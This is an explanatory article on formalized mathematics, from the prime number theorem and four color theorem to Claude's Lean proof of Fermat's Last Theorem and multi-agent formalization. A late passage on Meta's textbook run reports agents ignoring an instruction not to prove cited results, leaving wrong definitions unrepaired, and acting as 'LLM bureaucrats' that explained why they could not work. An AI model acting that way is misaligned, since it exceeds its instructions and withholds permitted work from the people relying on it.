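Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. The prime number theorem is that the ratio of π(x) to x/ln x tends to 1 as x grows. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and x/ln x is about 72,382, so the ratio there is about 1.08.

Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem in 1896 using complex analysis. In 1948 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that avoids complex analysis but is more intricate. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University and three colleagues completed the first formal proof in 2004, in Isabelle. They chose the Selberg–Erdős argument because Isabelle's library at the time had limits, derivatives and logarithms but almost no theory of integration, which the older proof needs throughout.

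The main step is Selberg's formula, in which p and q stand for primes:

Σ (ln p)² over p ≤ x, plus Σ ln p · ln q over pq ≤ x, equals 2x ln x + O(x).

The term O(x) stands for an error of at most some constant times x. Mathematicians working on paper add and multiply such terms almost without thinking. Avigad and colleagues had to justify each step, so they built a small library for O notation to make the work manageable.

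Their work illustrates the de Bruijn factor, the ratio of the length of a formal proof to the length of the informal proof. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed Automath, one of the first proof checkers, in the late 1960s. Wiedijk measured the factor for several texts and found values of around 4. He compressed the files first so that long names and blank space would not distort the result.

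Avigad and colleagues' files came to 673 pages, or roughly 30,000 lines. About 115 of those pages were number theory that they had inherited or did not need for this theorem, which leaves about 560. Selberg's paper is nine pages long, so the ratio is about 60. Most of the gap between 60 and 4 is background. If a ratio of 4 is roughly right for text that spells everything out, 560 formal pages correspond to about 140 textbook pages, and Selberg could assume that readers already knew nearly all of that material. A de Bruijn factor is therefore only meaningful if both texts assume the same background.

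Harrison took the opposite approach in HOL Light in 2008, first formalizing a good deal of complex analysis, including Cauchy's integral formula, and then a short analytic proof that Donald Newman had published in 1980. The complex analysis was useful for other theorems too, whereas much of the groundwork for Selberg's argument is specific to prime numbers. Once Isabelle had enough analysis, Manuel Eberl and Lawrence Paulson added an analytic proof there.

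### The four color theorem

The four color theorem already had a computer proof, by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken in 1976, but some mathematicians were uneasy about it for decades. If some maps needed five colors, there would be a smallest such map. The proof shows that this map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list. For each arrangement, one could shrink the map, color the smaller map with four colors and extend the coloring to the original, which contradicts the assumption that the original needs five. By the 1990s other mathematicians had reduced the list to 633 arrangements, still far too many to check by hand. The largest are surrounded by a ring of 14 regions, which can be colored in 199,291 ways, not counting those that differ only in which color is which.

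Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, started on a formal proof around 2000, at first with Benjamin Werner, and completed it in 2004. It is about 60,000 lines of Coq. To remove the need to trust the program that checks the arrangements, Gonthier wrote it in Coq's own language and proved it correct. Coq's kernel could then run the computation itself as part of checking the proof.

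The geometry was harder. Papers on map coloring rely on pictures, and some facts that are obvious from a picture are difficult to prove, such as that a closed loop has an inside and an outside. Gonthier replaced the pictures with a finite structure called a hypermap, which consists of a set of D elements called darts and three permutations of them. The cycles of these permutations represent the edges, nodes and faces of the map, and applying the three permutations in turn returns each dart to itself. If there are E, N and F cycles respectively and the map has C separate pieces, then the map fits in the plane exactly when E + N + F = D + 2C. This let the proof count cycles instead of reasoning about drawings, and proof assistants handle counting well. Gonthier had to connect hypermaps to regions of the actual plane only at the end.

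Lean had nothing comparable in November 2024. Myers pointed out in the discussion of the missing theorems that two of them, the four color theorem and the polyhedron formula, involve planar graphs. People had talked about formalizing structures like Gonthier's but had not agreed on how general to make them.

### The independence of the continuum hypothesis

The independence of the continuum hypothesis is a theorem about logic, so Jesse Michael Han and van Doorn had to start their Lean proof by defining first-order logic. Han (2019), in *Flypitch*, announced on 5 April 2019 that they had proved one half, that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis. The other half, that ZFC cannot disprove it, was complete on 20 September. Another Lean user calculated that the project had taken "just over a year". It was the first formal proof of the theorem in any system.

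van Doorn (2023), in *The Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis in Lean*, attributes the theorem to Paul Cohen, who invented a method called forcing for it in 1963. Han and van Doorn used a version in which a statement about sets need not be simply true or false. It has a value in a Boolean algebra, a system of values with a lowest element 0 for "false", a highest element 1 for "true" and usually many others in between, on which "and", "or" and "not" still obey their usual laws. They showed that all axioms of ZFC have the value 1 and that the rules of proof never lead from statements with value 1 to one with a lower value. A statement with a lower value therefore has no proof in ZFC.

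The proof now needs two suitable algebras. The first adds so many new real numbers that a set of intermediate size exists, and the continuum hypothesis has the value 0. The hard part is showing that the algebra does not also change which infinite sets count as larger than others, since the new real numbers would then be useless. The second algebra adds a function that puts all real numbers in a list of the smallest uncountable length. There the hypothesis has the value 1 and its negation has the value 0, so ZFC cannot prove the negation either.

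Lean's foundation is stronger than ZFC, so Han and van Doorn did not need the countable transitive model that the Isabelle proof assumes, and their final theorem is about provability itself. Gunther and colleagues finished later, working in a version of Isabelle based on set theory. They also found that the method needs only 21 instances of the replacement axiom beyond those the result itself requires.

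Han and van Doorn wrote their proof in Lean 3, which the Lean community now describes as "effectively obsolete". The proof must be translated before Lean 4 can check it.

### The 98th and 99th theorems

In February 2021, Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, announced Eberl's proof of Puiseux's theorem to other Isabelle users. Eberl said that Isabelle was now one theorem behind HOL Light and that, apart from Fermat's Last Theorem, only two theorems on the list had no formal proof in any system: the Fair Games Theorem and the Isoperimetric Theorem. Wiedijk was already planning a workshop, titled "I got 99 theorems, but Fermat ain't one", for the day the count reached 99.

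Nobody was quite sure what the first of the two, the "Fair Games Theorem", was. Eberl guessed that it meant the optional stopping theorem from probability. Wiedijk had made the same guess but could not confirm it because he had never managed to reach the people who compiled the list.

By the optional stopping theorem, a gambler can't beat a fair game by choosing when to quit, if the choice depends only on past results and there is a fixed latest round for quitting. Suppose a gambler bets 1 on a coin toss, doubles the bet after each loss, and quits after the first win or after three losses. The gambler wins 1 with probability 7/8 and loses 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 with probability 1/8, so the expected gain is 0. The theorem needs a latest round because without one the gambler would be certain to win 1.

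The more general version in Mathlib covers both fair games and games that favor the gambler, for which quitting later gives an expected fortune at least as high as quitting earlier. It also includes the converse. Eberl expected the proof to be simple once the background existed, but in Lean somebody had to build that background first. *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (Ying and Degenne, 2022) describes this work, which included defining conditional expectation, stopping times and martingales (fair games). It was among the first probability theory in the library.

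The Isoperimetric Theorem was a problem to state properly because there are several definitions of a region's perimeter. Eberl preferred one that makes the proof short. In this definition, due to Hermann Minkowski, a region of area A is enlarged to include all points within a distance ε of it, and its perimeter P is the rate at which the area grows as ε increases from 0. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result, the square root of the enlarged area is at least √A + ε√π. Squaring this gives an area of at least A + 2ε√(πA) + ε²π. The rate of growth at the start is therefore at least 2√(πA), so P² ≥ 4πA. The two sides are equal for a circle, so no region with the same perimeter has a larger area.

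Eberl was not satisfied with this, because it seemed close to "making the theorem true by defining things the right way". A proper proof should also show that Minkowski's perimeter agrees with the usual length of a curve. Mohammad Abdulaziz, another Isabelle user, agreed and warned that this would not be trivial.

The Isoperimetric Theorem was almost certainly the 99th. In *Towards Formalising the Isoperimetric Theorem*, a bachelor's thesis dated 28 August 2022, Straatsma (2022) took some first steps in HOL Light and described the theorem as not yet formally proved. Wiedijk supervised the thesis, so he and Straatsma are unlikely to have overlooked a proof. By 16 January 2023 Lean users had noticed a HOL Light proof for regions in the plane, and in February the count was 99. The Fair Games Theorem would then have been the 98th. Fermat's Last Theorem was the only one left from some time between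 August 2022 and January 2023 until 17 August 2026, a period of between three years and seven months and just under four years.

Other systems have since caught up on the plane version. A Mizar article from 2024, *Classical Isoperimetric Theorem*, formalizes a one-page proof by Peter Lax, though Mizar's own page still had the theorem on its to-do list in June 2025. Samarakkody (2026), in *Formalizing the Classical Isoperimetric Inequality in the Two-Dimensional Case*, used Lean and an approach due to Adolf Hurwitz that works directly with the length of the curve. In a common form of the argument, one scales the curve to length 2π, follows it at unit speed as (x(s), y(s)), and moves it so that x has average 0. Then x′² + y′² = 1, the area A is the integral of x·y′, and

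2π − 2A = ∫ (x′² − x²) ds + ∫ (x − y′)² ds.

The second integral is of a square, so it cannot be negative. For the first, we can write x as a sum of sine and cosine waves. Differentiating multiplies the size of the nth wave by n, so the integral of x′² is at least as large as that of x². So A is at most π, the area of a circle with perimeter 2π. Much of Samarakkody's work was on the facts about Fourier series that such an argument uses without proof.

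### Entries written by AI systems

AI systems also wrote entries on the page for theorems other than Fermat's Last Theorem. People had already formalized these theorems, but not in the proof assistants the AI systems used.

Two of them are the HOL Light proofs of Green's theorem and the continuum hypothesis. Green's theorem relates an integral around the edge of a region in the plane to one over its interior:

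∮ (P dx + Q dy) = ∬ (∂Q/∂x − ∂P/∂y) dx dy.

With P = −y/2 and Q = x/2, for example, the right side is the area of the region, so one can calculate the area by integrating around the edge. The only human-written proof of Green's theorem on Wiedijk's page is by Abdulaziz and Paulson, in Isabelle. The page has two human-written proofs of the independence of the continuum hypothesis, one by Han and van Doorn and one by Gunther and colleagues.

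The page doesn't date the two HOL Light entries. They can't be older than Claude Code, which came out in February 2025, and are more likely from 2026, when other reports of AI-written HOL Light proofs appeared. In February 2026 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) pointed to an addition to HOL Light in which a language model had translated proofs from mathematics textbooks. By April, according to *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), Harrison was autoformalizing topology and an entire textbook on probability. The method is a long loop in which the model writes part of a proof, the proof assistant reports the errors and the model tries again. Harrison, who shares the credit for Green's theorem, may well have made both entries this way. The entry for the continuum hypothesis credits only Claude Code, so it is unclear how much guidance a person gave, particularly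 on how to state the theorem.

On 12 June 2026, Paulson published *Fair Games Theorem*, an Isabelle proof of that theorem, more than five years after Eberl had named it as missing. Claude translated the proof from Mathlib's version, and Paulson polished the result by hand. Isabelle already had much of the probability theory the proof needed, so this was a favorable case. It is still a change from 2021, when Eberl's suggestion to "port something over from HOL Light" meant substantial work for a person. A language model can rewrite a proof to use the definitions the target library already has, whereas Carneiro's conversion algorithm follows a fixed translation from one logic to another.

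Paulson had also used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove the Urysohn metrization theorem, a result in topology that is not on the list. This took about two and a half hours and produced 275 lines of Isabelle. Claude followed the proof in James Munkres's textbook and finished without help.

Lean's proof of Green's theorem comes from Tau Ceti, a library that builds on Mathlib. Wiedijk credits the proof to "the Tau Ceti contributors", and it must date from after November 2024, when the theorem was still on the Lean users' list of missing ones. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative are setting up Tau Ceti with academic and industry partners, who want a significant part of AI formalization to happen in an open library under human direction. People write the review criteria and the roadmaps that determine what the library should contain. AI systems write all the definitions and proofs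 and review each other's work against those criteria.

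## Choosing a route to Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2005, ten years after Wiles published his proof, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing it. Most of the work lay in the earlier results that Wiles cited, outside the 129 pages of his paper. In his April talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) estimated that a full proof would be 2,000 to 3,000 pages long. When he applied for funding in 2023, a typical formalization project covered a few hundred pages at most.

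The definitions were an even bigger obstacle than the length. The four color theorem has a long proof, but it is about maps, which take only a few lines to define. Wiles's proof is about objects that take a graduate student months to learn, and they must be defined in Lean before anyone can state a lemma about them. In February 2020, with 95 theorems on the list done, Buzzard wrote that "FLT is just silly" as a target and suggested ten others. *A formalization of Deligne's theorem* (Karatarakis, 2024) describes work on one of these, which was only to state, not prove, a theorem of Pierre Deligne. Buzzard had called it "a million miles away from anything in any theorem prover". The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on a special case of Deligne's theorem, which would also have to be proved.

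All known proofs have the same outline. They assume that a counterexample exists, build an elliptic curve from it, extract a Galois representation from the curve, link the representation to a modular form, and show that no such modular form exists.

### From a counterexample to a curve

Suppose aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some n ≥ 3. If n has an odd prime factor p, then n = kp, and (aᵏ)ᵖ + (bᵏ)ᵖ = (cᵏ)ᵖ is a counterexample with exponent p. Otherwise, n is a power of 2 and therefore a multiple of 4, and the same step gives a counterexample with exponent 4. Fermat ruled out exponent 4 and Leonhard Euler ruled out exponent 3, so a proof only needs to cover primes p ≥ 5.

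The next step is to tidy up the counterexample. Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, part of the plan for Buzzard's project, explains how. Dividing by any common factor leaves three numbers of which no two share a factor, so exactly one is even. Since p is odd, one can move terms across the equation and change signs until b is the even one and a leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. (The numbers may now be negative.)

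The Frey curve of this counterexample is

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

It is an elliptic curve, which here means a curve y² = f(x), where f is a cubic polynomial with three different roots, together with one extra point "at infinity". Yves Hellegouarch had studied such curves in the late 1960s. In 1986 Gerhard Frey proposed using them to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, with what McLarty calls "crucial input" from Jean-Pierre Serre.

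The curve is strange because of its discriminant, a number whose prime factors include every prime at which the curve degenerates. Apart from a power of 2, the discriminant is the product of the squared differences between the roots 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ. These differences are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, and the last equals cᵖ because a, b and c are a counterexample. The discriminant is therefore (abc)²ᵖ up to a power of 2, so the exponent of every odd prime in its factorization is a multiple of p.

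The Frey curve is also semistable, which means that it degenerates at a prime only in the mildest way, by crossing itself at a single point. The conditions on a and b ensure this at the prime 2.

### The points of order p

The points of an elliptic curve can be added. The point at infinity is the zero, and three points on a straight line add up to zero. A point has order p if p is the smallest positive number of copies of it that add up to zero. Over the complex numbers, the points of order p together with zero form a set of p² points, whose coordinates are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with rational coefficients). The set behaves like a plane over the whole numbers modulo p, so a pair of whole numbers modulo p describes each point.

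The absolute Galois group of the rational numbers consists of the permutations of the algebraic numbers that respect addition and multiplication. Because the Frey curve has rational coefficients, each permutation takes points on the curve to points on the curve and preserves their sums. It therefore acts on the p² points as a two-by-two matrix of numbers modulo p. This assignment of matrices to permutations is the curve's mod p Galois representation. The representation is reducible if there is a line through zero in the plane that every permutation maps to itself, and irreducible otherwise.

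Normally one can tell from an elliptic curve's representation at which primes the curve degenerates, because the representation "ramifies" there. The Frey curve's mod p representation does not ramify at odd primes other than p, because the exponent of each such prime in the discriminant is a multiple of p. Similarly, the cube root of 250 is 5 times the cube root of 2, since 250 = 5³ × 2, so the factor 5 does not affect which numbers one can build from the root.

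Barry Mazur's work proves that the representation is irreducible. In 1977 he proved that an elliptic curve with rational coefficients has at most 16 rational points of finite order. If the representation were reducible, further arguments show that either the Frey curve or a close relative would have a rational point of order p. Both curves also have four rational points that give zero when doubled. On the Frey curve these are the point at infinity and the three points where y = 0. Adding these to the multiples of the point of order p would give 4p rational points of finite order, which is at least 20 and exceeds Mazur's limit.

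### Showing that the curve is modular

A modular form of weight 2 and level N is a function f on the upper half of the complex plane that is differentiable in the complex sense and satisfies

f((rz + s)/(tz + u)) = (tz + u)² f(z)

for all whole numbers r, s, t, u with ru − st = 1 and t divisible by N. It must also stay under control near certain boundary points, called cusps, and it is a cusp form if it vanishes there. Since f(z + 1) = f(z), one can write a cusp form as a series a₁q + a₂q² + a₃q³ + …, where q = e^(2πiz).

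An elliptic curve is modular if there is a cusp form of weight 2 whose coefficient a_ℓ, for almost every prime ℓ, equals ℓ + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo ℓ. The curve y² + y = x³ − x², for example, has 5 points modulo 2 and 5 points modulo 3, including the point at infinity, so a₂ = 3 − 5 = −2 and a₃ = 4 − 5 = −1. A cusp form of level 11 starts q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + …, and its coefficients match the curve at almost all primes. Wiles proved that every semistable elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

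He started with the prime 3. The 48 invertible two-by-two matrices modulo 3 form, if one ignores scalar multiples, the same group as the permutations of four objects. This group is solvable, which is why quartic equations can be solved by a formula. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had shown, with a great deal of analysis, that representations with solvable groups of this kind come from modular forms. As long as the curve's mod 3 representation is irreducible, their theorem supplies a modular form whose coefficients agree with the curve's point counts modulo 3. The method fails for the prime 5 because the corresponding group, the permutations of five objects, is not solvable.

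Agreement modulo 3 is much weaker than equality, since it would allow a coefficient of 1 where the point count gives −2. Wiles's main theorem, a modularity lifting theorem, shows that in this case agreement modulo 3 implies the existence of a form that also agrees modulo 9, 27, 81 and so on. The coefficients of that form equal the point counts, because two whole numbers that agree modulo every power of 3 are equal.

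To prove the lifting theorem, Wiles compared two rings. The deformation ring R describes every way of extending the mod 3 representation to higher powers of 3 that satisfies the conditions an elliptic curve would impose. The Hecke algebra T describes the extensions that come from modular forms. R describes these extensions too, so there is a map from R onto T. The "R = T" theorem states that this map is an isomorphism, so all the extensions come from modular forms, including the one that belongs to the curve. The gap in Wiles's 1993 proof was in this step. Taylor and Wiles closed it by allowing ramification at chosen additional primes, which enlarges both rings in a controlled way and makes them easier to compare.

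That leaves the case where the mod 3 representation is reducible. This can happen for a Frey curve, because 4 × 3 = 12 is within Mazur's limit of 16. Wiles then switched to the prime 5, where the representation is irreducible because 4 × 5 = 20 is over the limit. Langlands and Tunnell's theorem doesn't apply at 5, so he found a second elliptic curve with the same mod 5 representation and an irreducible mod 3 representation. The argument at 3 shows that the second curve is modular, so the mod 5 representation it shares with the Frey curve comes from a modular form. A lifting theorem at 5 then shows that the Frey curve is modular too.

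### Down to level 2

The level of the Frey curve's modular form is the product of all primes that divide abc. If these were 2, 3, 5 and 7, for instance, the level would be 210. Many cusp forms have such levels, so there is no contradiction yet.

Kenneth Ribet's level-lowering theorem applies to an irreducible mod p representation that comes from a cusp form of some level. If the representation is unramified at a prime factor of that level, then under suitable conditions it also comes from a cusp form whose level lacks that factor. The representation here is unramified at the odd primes that divide abc, apart from p itself, for which a similar condition holds. Removing the odd primes lowers the level in the example from 210 to 2. The theorem can't remove 2 as well, because if 2^k is the highest power of 2 dividing b, the exponent of 2 in the minimal discriminant is 2pk − 8, which is not a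 multiple of p for any p ≥ 5.

There are no nonzero cusp forms of weight 2 and level 2. Each level N has a surface, the modular curve X₀(N), and the number of independent cusp forms of weight 2 and level N is the number of holes in that surface. For N = 2 the surface is a sphere, which has no holes. The lowest level whose surface has a hole is 11, the level of the form in the example above. The Frey curve's representation would therefore have to come from a form that does not exist, so there is no counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

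Mazur's result is essential because Ribet's theorem requires an irreducible representation. Modular forms of weight 2 and level 2 that are not cusp forms exist and correspond to reducible representations, so without irreducibility there would be no contradiction. Imperial College London's plan presents the whole proof as two deep theorems about the same representation, one by Mazur showing that it is irreducible and one by Wiles, Taylor, Ribet and others showing that it is reducible.

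### The small exponents

Exponent 3 needs its own proof because it does not follow from Wiles's general argument, as Brasca (2024) noted in *Project idea* when proposing the case to participants at a Lean workshop. One reason is that Mazur's limit of 16 does not exclude the 12 points counted above. The participants formalized a proof for Mathlib, which already had one for exponent 4. Isabelle had contained proofs for both exponents since 2007, when Roelof Oosterhuis formalized them in a master's thesis.

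The Claude proof also needs separate arguments for some larger exponents because of how it proves irreducibility. Buzzard wrote on Xena that the proof through the Frey curve works only for p ≥ 17, while Anthropic gives the range of the argument taken from Mazur as p = 11 and p ≥ 17. The difference comes from Mazur's method.

Every point on X₀(p) except the two cusps, 0 and ∞, represents an elliptic curve together with a subgroup of order p. If a Frey curve had a rational point of order p, it would give a rational point on X₀(p) that reduces to the cusp ∞ modulo 3 and to the cusp 0 modulo another prime. Mazur studied differences between points of X₀(p) in a group called the Eisenstein quotient, and proved that this group has only finitely many rational points. The difference between the two cusps would then have to be zero in this group. But the order of that difference is the numerator of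 (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms, so there is a contradiction whenever the numerator is greater than 1.

| p | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p − 1)/12 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| Numerator | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

From 17 on, the fraction is greater than 1, so its numerator is at least 2 and the method always works. It also works for 11, but not for 5, 7 or 13. The two accounts are therefore compatible, because Buzzard gives the point from which the method has no exceptions. Whichever account describes the final proof more exactly, the theorem is unaffected, because Lean users had already proved it for exponent 11 by an older method.

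### Regular primes

The older method is Ernst Kummer's, from the middle of the 19th century. Let ζ be a complex number other than 1 with ζᵖ = 1. Then the left side of xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ factors as

(x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) … (x + ζᵖ⁻¹y).

The factors belong to the ring ℤ[ζ], which consists of all sums of whole-number multiples of powers of ζ. If numbers in this ring had unique prime factorizations, as ordinary whole numbers do, and the factors had no primes in common, then each factor would be a pth power times a unit (a number that divides 1). But unique factorization often fails. A whole number called the class number measures this failure and is 1 when factorization is unique. Kummer realized that his argument still works if p does not divide the class number. Such primes are called regular. For p = 23, for example, the class number is 3, so factorization is not unique but 23 is still regular.

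The proof has two cases. In the first, p divides none of x, y and z. Best, Birkbeck and Brasca finished formalizing this case with a fourth contributor in October 2022, after a little less than a year, and describe the work in *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes* (2023). Buzzard linked to this paper when he wrote that the small exponents were already done, but it is not enough on its own because it lacks the second case.

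*A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (Best, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2024) adds the second case, where p divides one of the three numbers. From any solution, the proof constructs another in which a certain power of 1 − ζ is smaller, and this cannot go on forever. Each round produces an unwanted unit, which has to be absorbed into a pth power. This is possible by Kummer's lemma, which states that for a regular prime p, every unit of ℤ[ζ] that differs from an integer by a multiple of p is itself a pth power.

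Many proofs of Kummer's lemma use class field theory or p-adic analysis, which Mathlib did not have. Best and colleagues instead used Theorems 90 to 94 from David Hilbert's 19th-century account of algebraic number theory. Theorem 90 is famous, but they had not known three of the others. Because old proofs need less machinery, Best and colleagues recommend looking for them before formalizing a theorem. To avoid formalizing unnecessary definitions, they also worked backwards, first proving the second case assuming Kummer's lemma and then choosing a proof of the lemma.

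The project came to about 10,000 lines. Best and colleagues thought that about 6,000 of these belonged in Mathlib, which already had about half of that material. Their work also exposed a problem with Mathlib's definition of the ring of integers of a number field (ℤ[ζ] is one such ring). The definition made Lean search repeatedly for a meaningless kind of multiplication, which slowed the project so much that it was almost impossible to continue. A small change to the definition fixed the problem.

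Applying a general theorem about regular primes to a particular exponent requires a proof that the exponent is regular. Buzzard correctly remarked that the smallest irregular prime is 37, but Lean would need a proof of this. Best and colleagues had proved in Lean that 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 are regular, which covers every odd prime below 17 and is just enough to fill the gap left by Mazur's method. For larger primes, computing the class number directly quickly becomes impractical. Kummer found a better test, which shows that an odd prime p is regular if it does not divide the numerator of any of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃, a sequence of easily computed fractions. (The paper mistakenly says "denominator".) By this test, the only irregular primes up to 100 are 37, 59 and 67. Best and colleagues planned to formalize the test but had not yet done so.

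Regular primes alone could never have completed the list. There are infinitely many irregular primes, and Kummer's argument does not apply to them.

### Two routes through the proof

Buzzard's project at Imperial College London has about £1 million from the EPSRC, a British public research funder, for October 2024 to September 2029. The grant pays for Buzzard's release from teaching and administration. The five-year aim is to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s; Buzzard did not promise a complete proof. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, an introduction to the project, sets the cutoff at 31 December 1989 and allows anything published by then, including Mazur's theorem, to be assumed for now. This is roughly like formalizing the papers of Wiles and Taylor without the works they cite, except that the project follows a different proof.

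Taylor planned that proof with Buzzard's advice about what would be easy or hard in Lean. It uses later improvements by Chandrashekhar Khare, Jean-Pierre Wintenberger, Mark Kisin and others. In outline, the proof places the Frey curve's mod p representation in a family with one member for each prime, then examines the member for 3. The ramification conditions there are too strict for any irreducible representation to satisfy, so the original representation is reducible. To construct the family, one first shows that the representation becomes modular over a number field larger than the rationals. This requires Hilbert modular forms, the counterpart of modular forms for such fields.

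Claude followed an older route, from Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof. This route is essentially the argument described above, and Claude proved all of it from Lean's axioms.

| Result | Imperial project, to 2029 | Claude's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur's theorem | Assumed | Proved as far as needed |
| Langlands–Tunnell theorem | Not used | Proved as far as needed |
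| Ribet's level lowering | Not used | Proved as far as needed |
| Modularity lifting | To be proved in a general form | Proved as far as needed |
| Galois representations of Hilbert modular forms | Assumed | Not used |

The modern route is attractive if one may assume the theorems of the 1980s. It replaces two difficult steps and leads to the methods that number theorists use today, which suits a project meant to be useful to them. The advantage is less clear for a proof that assumes nothing, which would also require formalizing the theory behind Hilbert modular forms. The route avoids the Langlands–Tunnell theorem but still needs some of the analysis behind it. The Imperial project assumes Langlands's theorem on cyclic base change, which relates modular forms over different number fields and is a main ingredient in the proof of Langlands–Tunnell.

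The older route has heavy requirements too. Claude had to develop modular curves and their Jacobians (groups made from differences of points), Hecke algebras, and finite flat group schemes, which describe how the points of order p behave modulo p. Ribet's step also needs a second family of curves, which come from quaternion algebras. Claude's opening reduction still follows the Imperial plan, and 106 of Claude's files are adapted from the Imperial project and the regular-primes project.

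### The Imperial project by spring 2026

After six months, Buzzard wrote in *accelerating FLT (with tactics or AI)* (2025) that the best way to get other people involved was to write out more of the mathematics, state more results with `sorry` in place of a proof, and set more tasks. He spent most of 2025 working with several collaborators on a theorem that a certain space of automorphic forms (a broad generalization of modular forms) is finite-dimensional. By April 2026, the proof contained no `sorry`. Mathematicians had known the result since the 1960s, so the project could have assumed it, but Buzzard wanted the objects involved to be in Mathlib.

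In a graduate course in early 2026, Buzzard reduced Fermat's Last Theorem on paper to an exact list of theorems from the 1980s plus one modularity lifting theorem, which he planned to prove in three further lectures. After that, either he or his doctoral student Andrew Yang, who had already made some progress, would start formalizing the proof of the lifting theorem. This was the main new theorem of the project's first phase, and it was still largely unformalized. Buzzard expected to have a clear plan for the whole reduction by the end of 2026 and remained confident of finishing it by 2029.

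Buzzard was much more doubtful about a complete proof. In March 2026 a team at Meta had used AI agents to formalize a 700-page combinatorics textbook in a week, and at that rate a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take three or four weeks. But he objected that AI systems had so far succeeded where the definitions were either short or already in Mathlib. When he asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms in Lean, the first two attempts were wrong and the third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself.

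He therefore challenged AI developers to formalize Mazur's theorem. Mathlib already has everything needed to state the theorem, but its 150-page proof requires a detailed theory of modular curves. He saw no path to a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2029, and remarked that "AI optimists" would predict one within a year. Claude finished a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a little over four months later, including the part of Mazur's work that it requires.

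## Dividing the proof among AI agents

A single AI agent would have taken far too long to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. It would also have kept losing track of the rest of the project, because a language model can only process a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic therefore ran many agents in parallel. It reports that in several early attempts, the agents had some success but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University lab of Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen, two of Prove2Me's creators.

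The failed attempts supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding automatically generated boilerplate. That is about 700,000 lines, roughly a third the size of Mathlib. The often-quoted eleven days cover only the successful attempt, which could build on this material.

### Why shared files become a bottleneck

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why many agents can't work effectively by filling gaps in a shared outline of the proof, a set of Lean files with `sorry` wherever a proof is missing. First, when an agent changes a file, Lean recompiles every file that depends on it, even if the agent only replaced one correct proof with another. Second, agents who edit the same files interfere with each other, because one agent's lemma often depends on a definition that another is rewriting.

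The Meta team that formalized a combinatorics textbook in March 2026 used shared files and kept detailed records. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 produced 130,000 lines of Lean in a week. It gives the book's length as more than 500 pages, not the 700 that Buzzard mentioned. The agents formalized all 340 theorems and definitions that the team chose as targets.

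Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and proposed a small change, typically around 100 lines. Two other agents reviewed the change, one for the mathematics and one for code quality. The change then joined a single queue, and a program added it to the main version if the whole project still compiled. By the time a change reached the front, the main version was often different, and the agent had to revise its work and queue again. Some agents gave up and filed a report about the problem. The system launched another agent for each report, which made the queue longer.

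Only 12% of the runs ended with a change in the main version. More than half of the text the model processed was in runs that broke off, mostly because of technical trouble early in the week. Another 16% of the runs ended because the agent reported that it could not continue until someone else had finished something. The agents often wrote down what they were waiting for, but the system did not use this information and launched them again.

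The agents also lacked an overview of the mathematics. Three of them independently defined the same kind of partition (a way of writing a number as a sum). Another agent then added a shared definition to replace all three, so the project briefly contained four. More seriously, both of the project's definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution, a rearrangement of tables of numbers that the textbook takes five pages to define, were wrong. Agents proved the lemmas that happened to hold for a wrong definition and posted counterexamples to the others, but none of them repaired the definition. Elsewhere, agents began to develop a whole theory to prove a formula for counting domino tilings, although they had been instructed not to prove results that the textbook only cites.

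When Gloeckle and colleagues set stricter rules that required agents to document exactly what was blocking them, some turned into "LLM bureaucrats" that explained why they couldn't work. With looser rules, the agents took more initiative but duplicated more work. The team stopped the run a few times and had separate agents report on what remained to be done, which helped.

### How Prove2Me works

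Prove2Me gives each theorem its own card instead of using the shared files. A card contains a plain-language explanation, a list of imports, and a formal statement ending in `sorry`. Nobody can change a card after an agent publishes it. Proofs are separate files, and one card can have several. The platform accepts a proof if it compiles, has no `sorry` or new axioms of its own, and proves exactly the statement on the card.

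A proof may import other cards, including cards that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch. The argument for the irrationality of √2 contains a small example:

```lean
import Mathlib

-- a card that is still open
theorem even_of_even_square (a : ℕ) (h : 2 ∣ a * a) : 2 ∣ a := by sorry

-- a proof-sketch for a second card, which uses the first
theorem four_dvd_square (a : ℕ) (h : 2 ∣ a * a) : 2 * 2 ∣ a * a :=
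  mul_dvd_mul (even_of_even_square a h) (even_of_even_square a h)
```

The sign `∣` means "divides". The first card states that a is even if a² is even. The second states that a² is then divisible by 4, and its proof multiplies the first result by itself. The two would be in separate files on the platform. The second proof is complete except that it relies on the first card, so once somebody proves the first, the platform can mark the second as proved without anyone looking at the sketch again.

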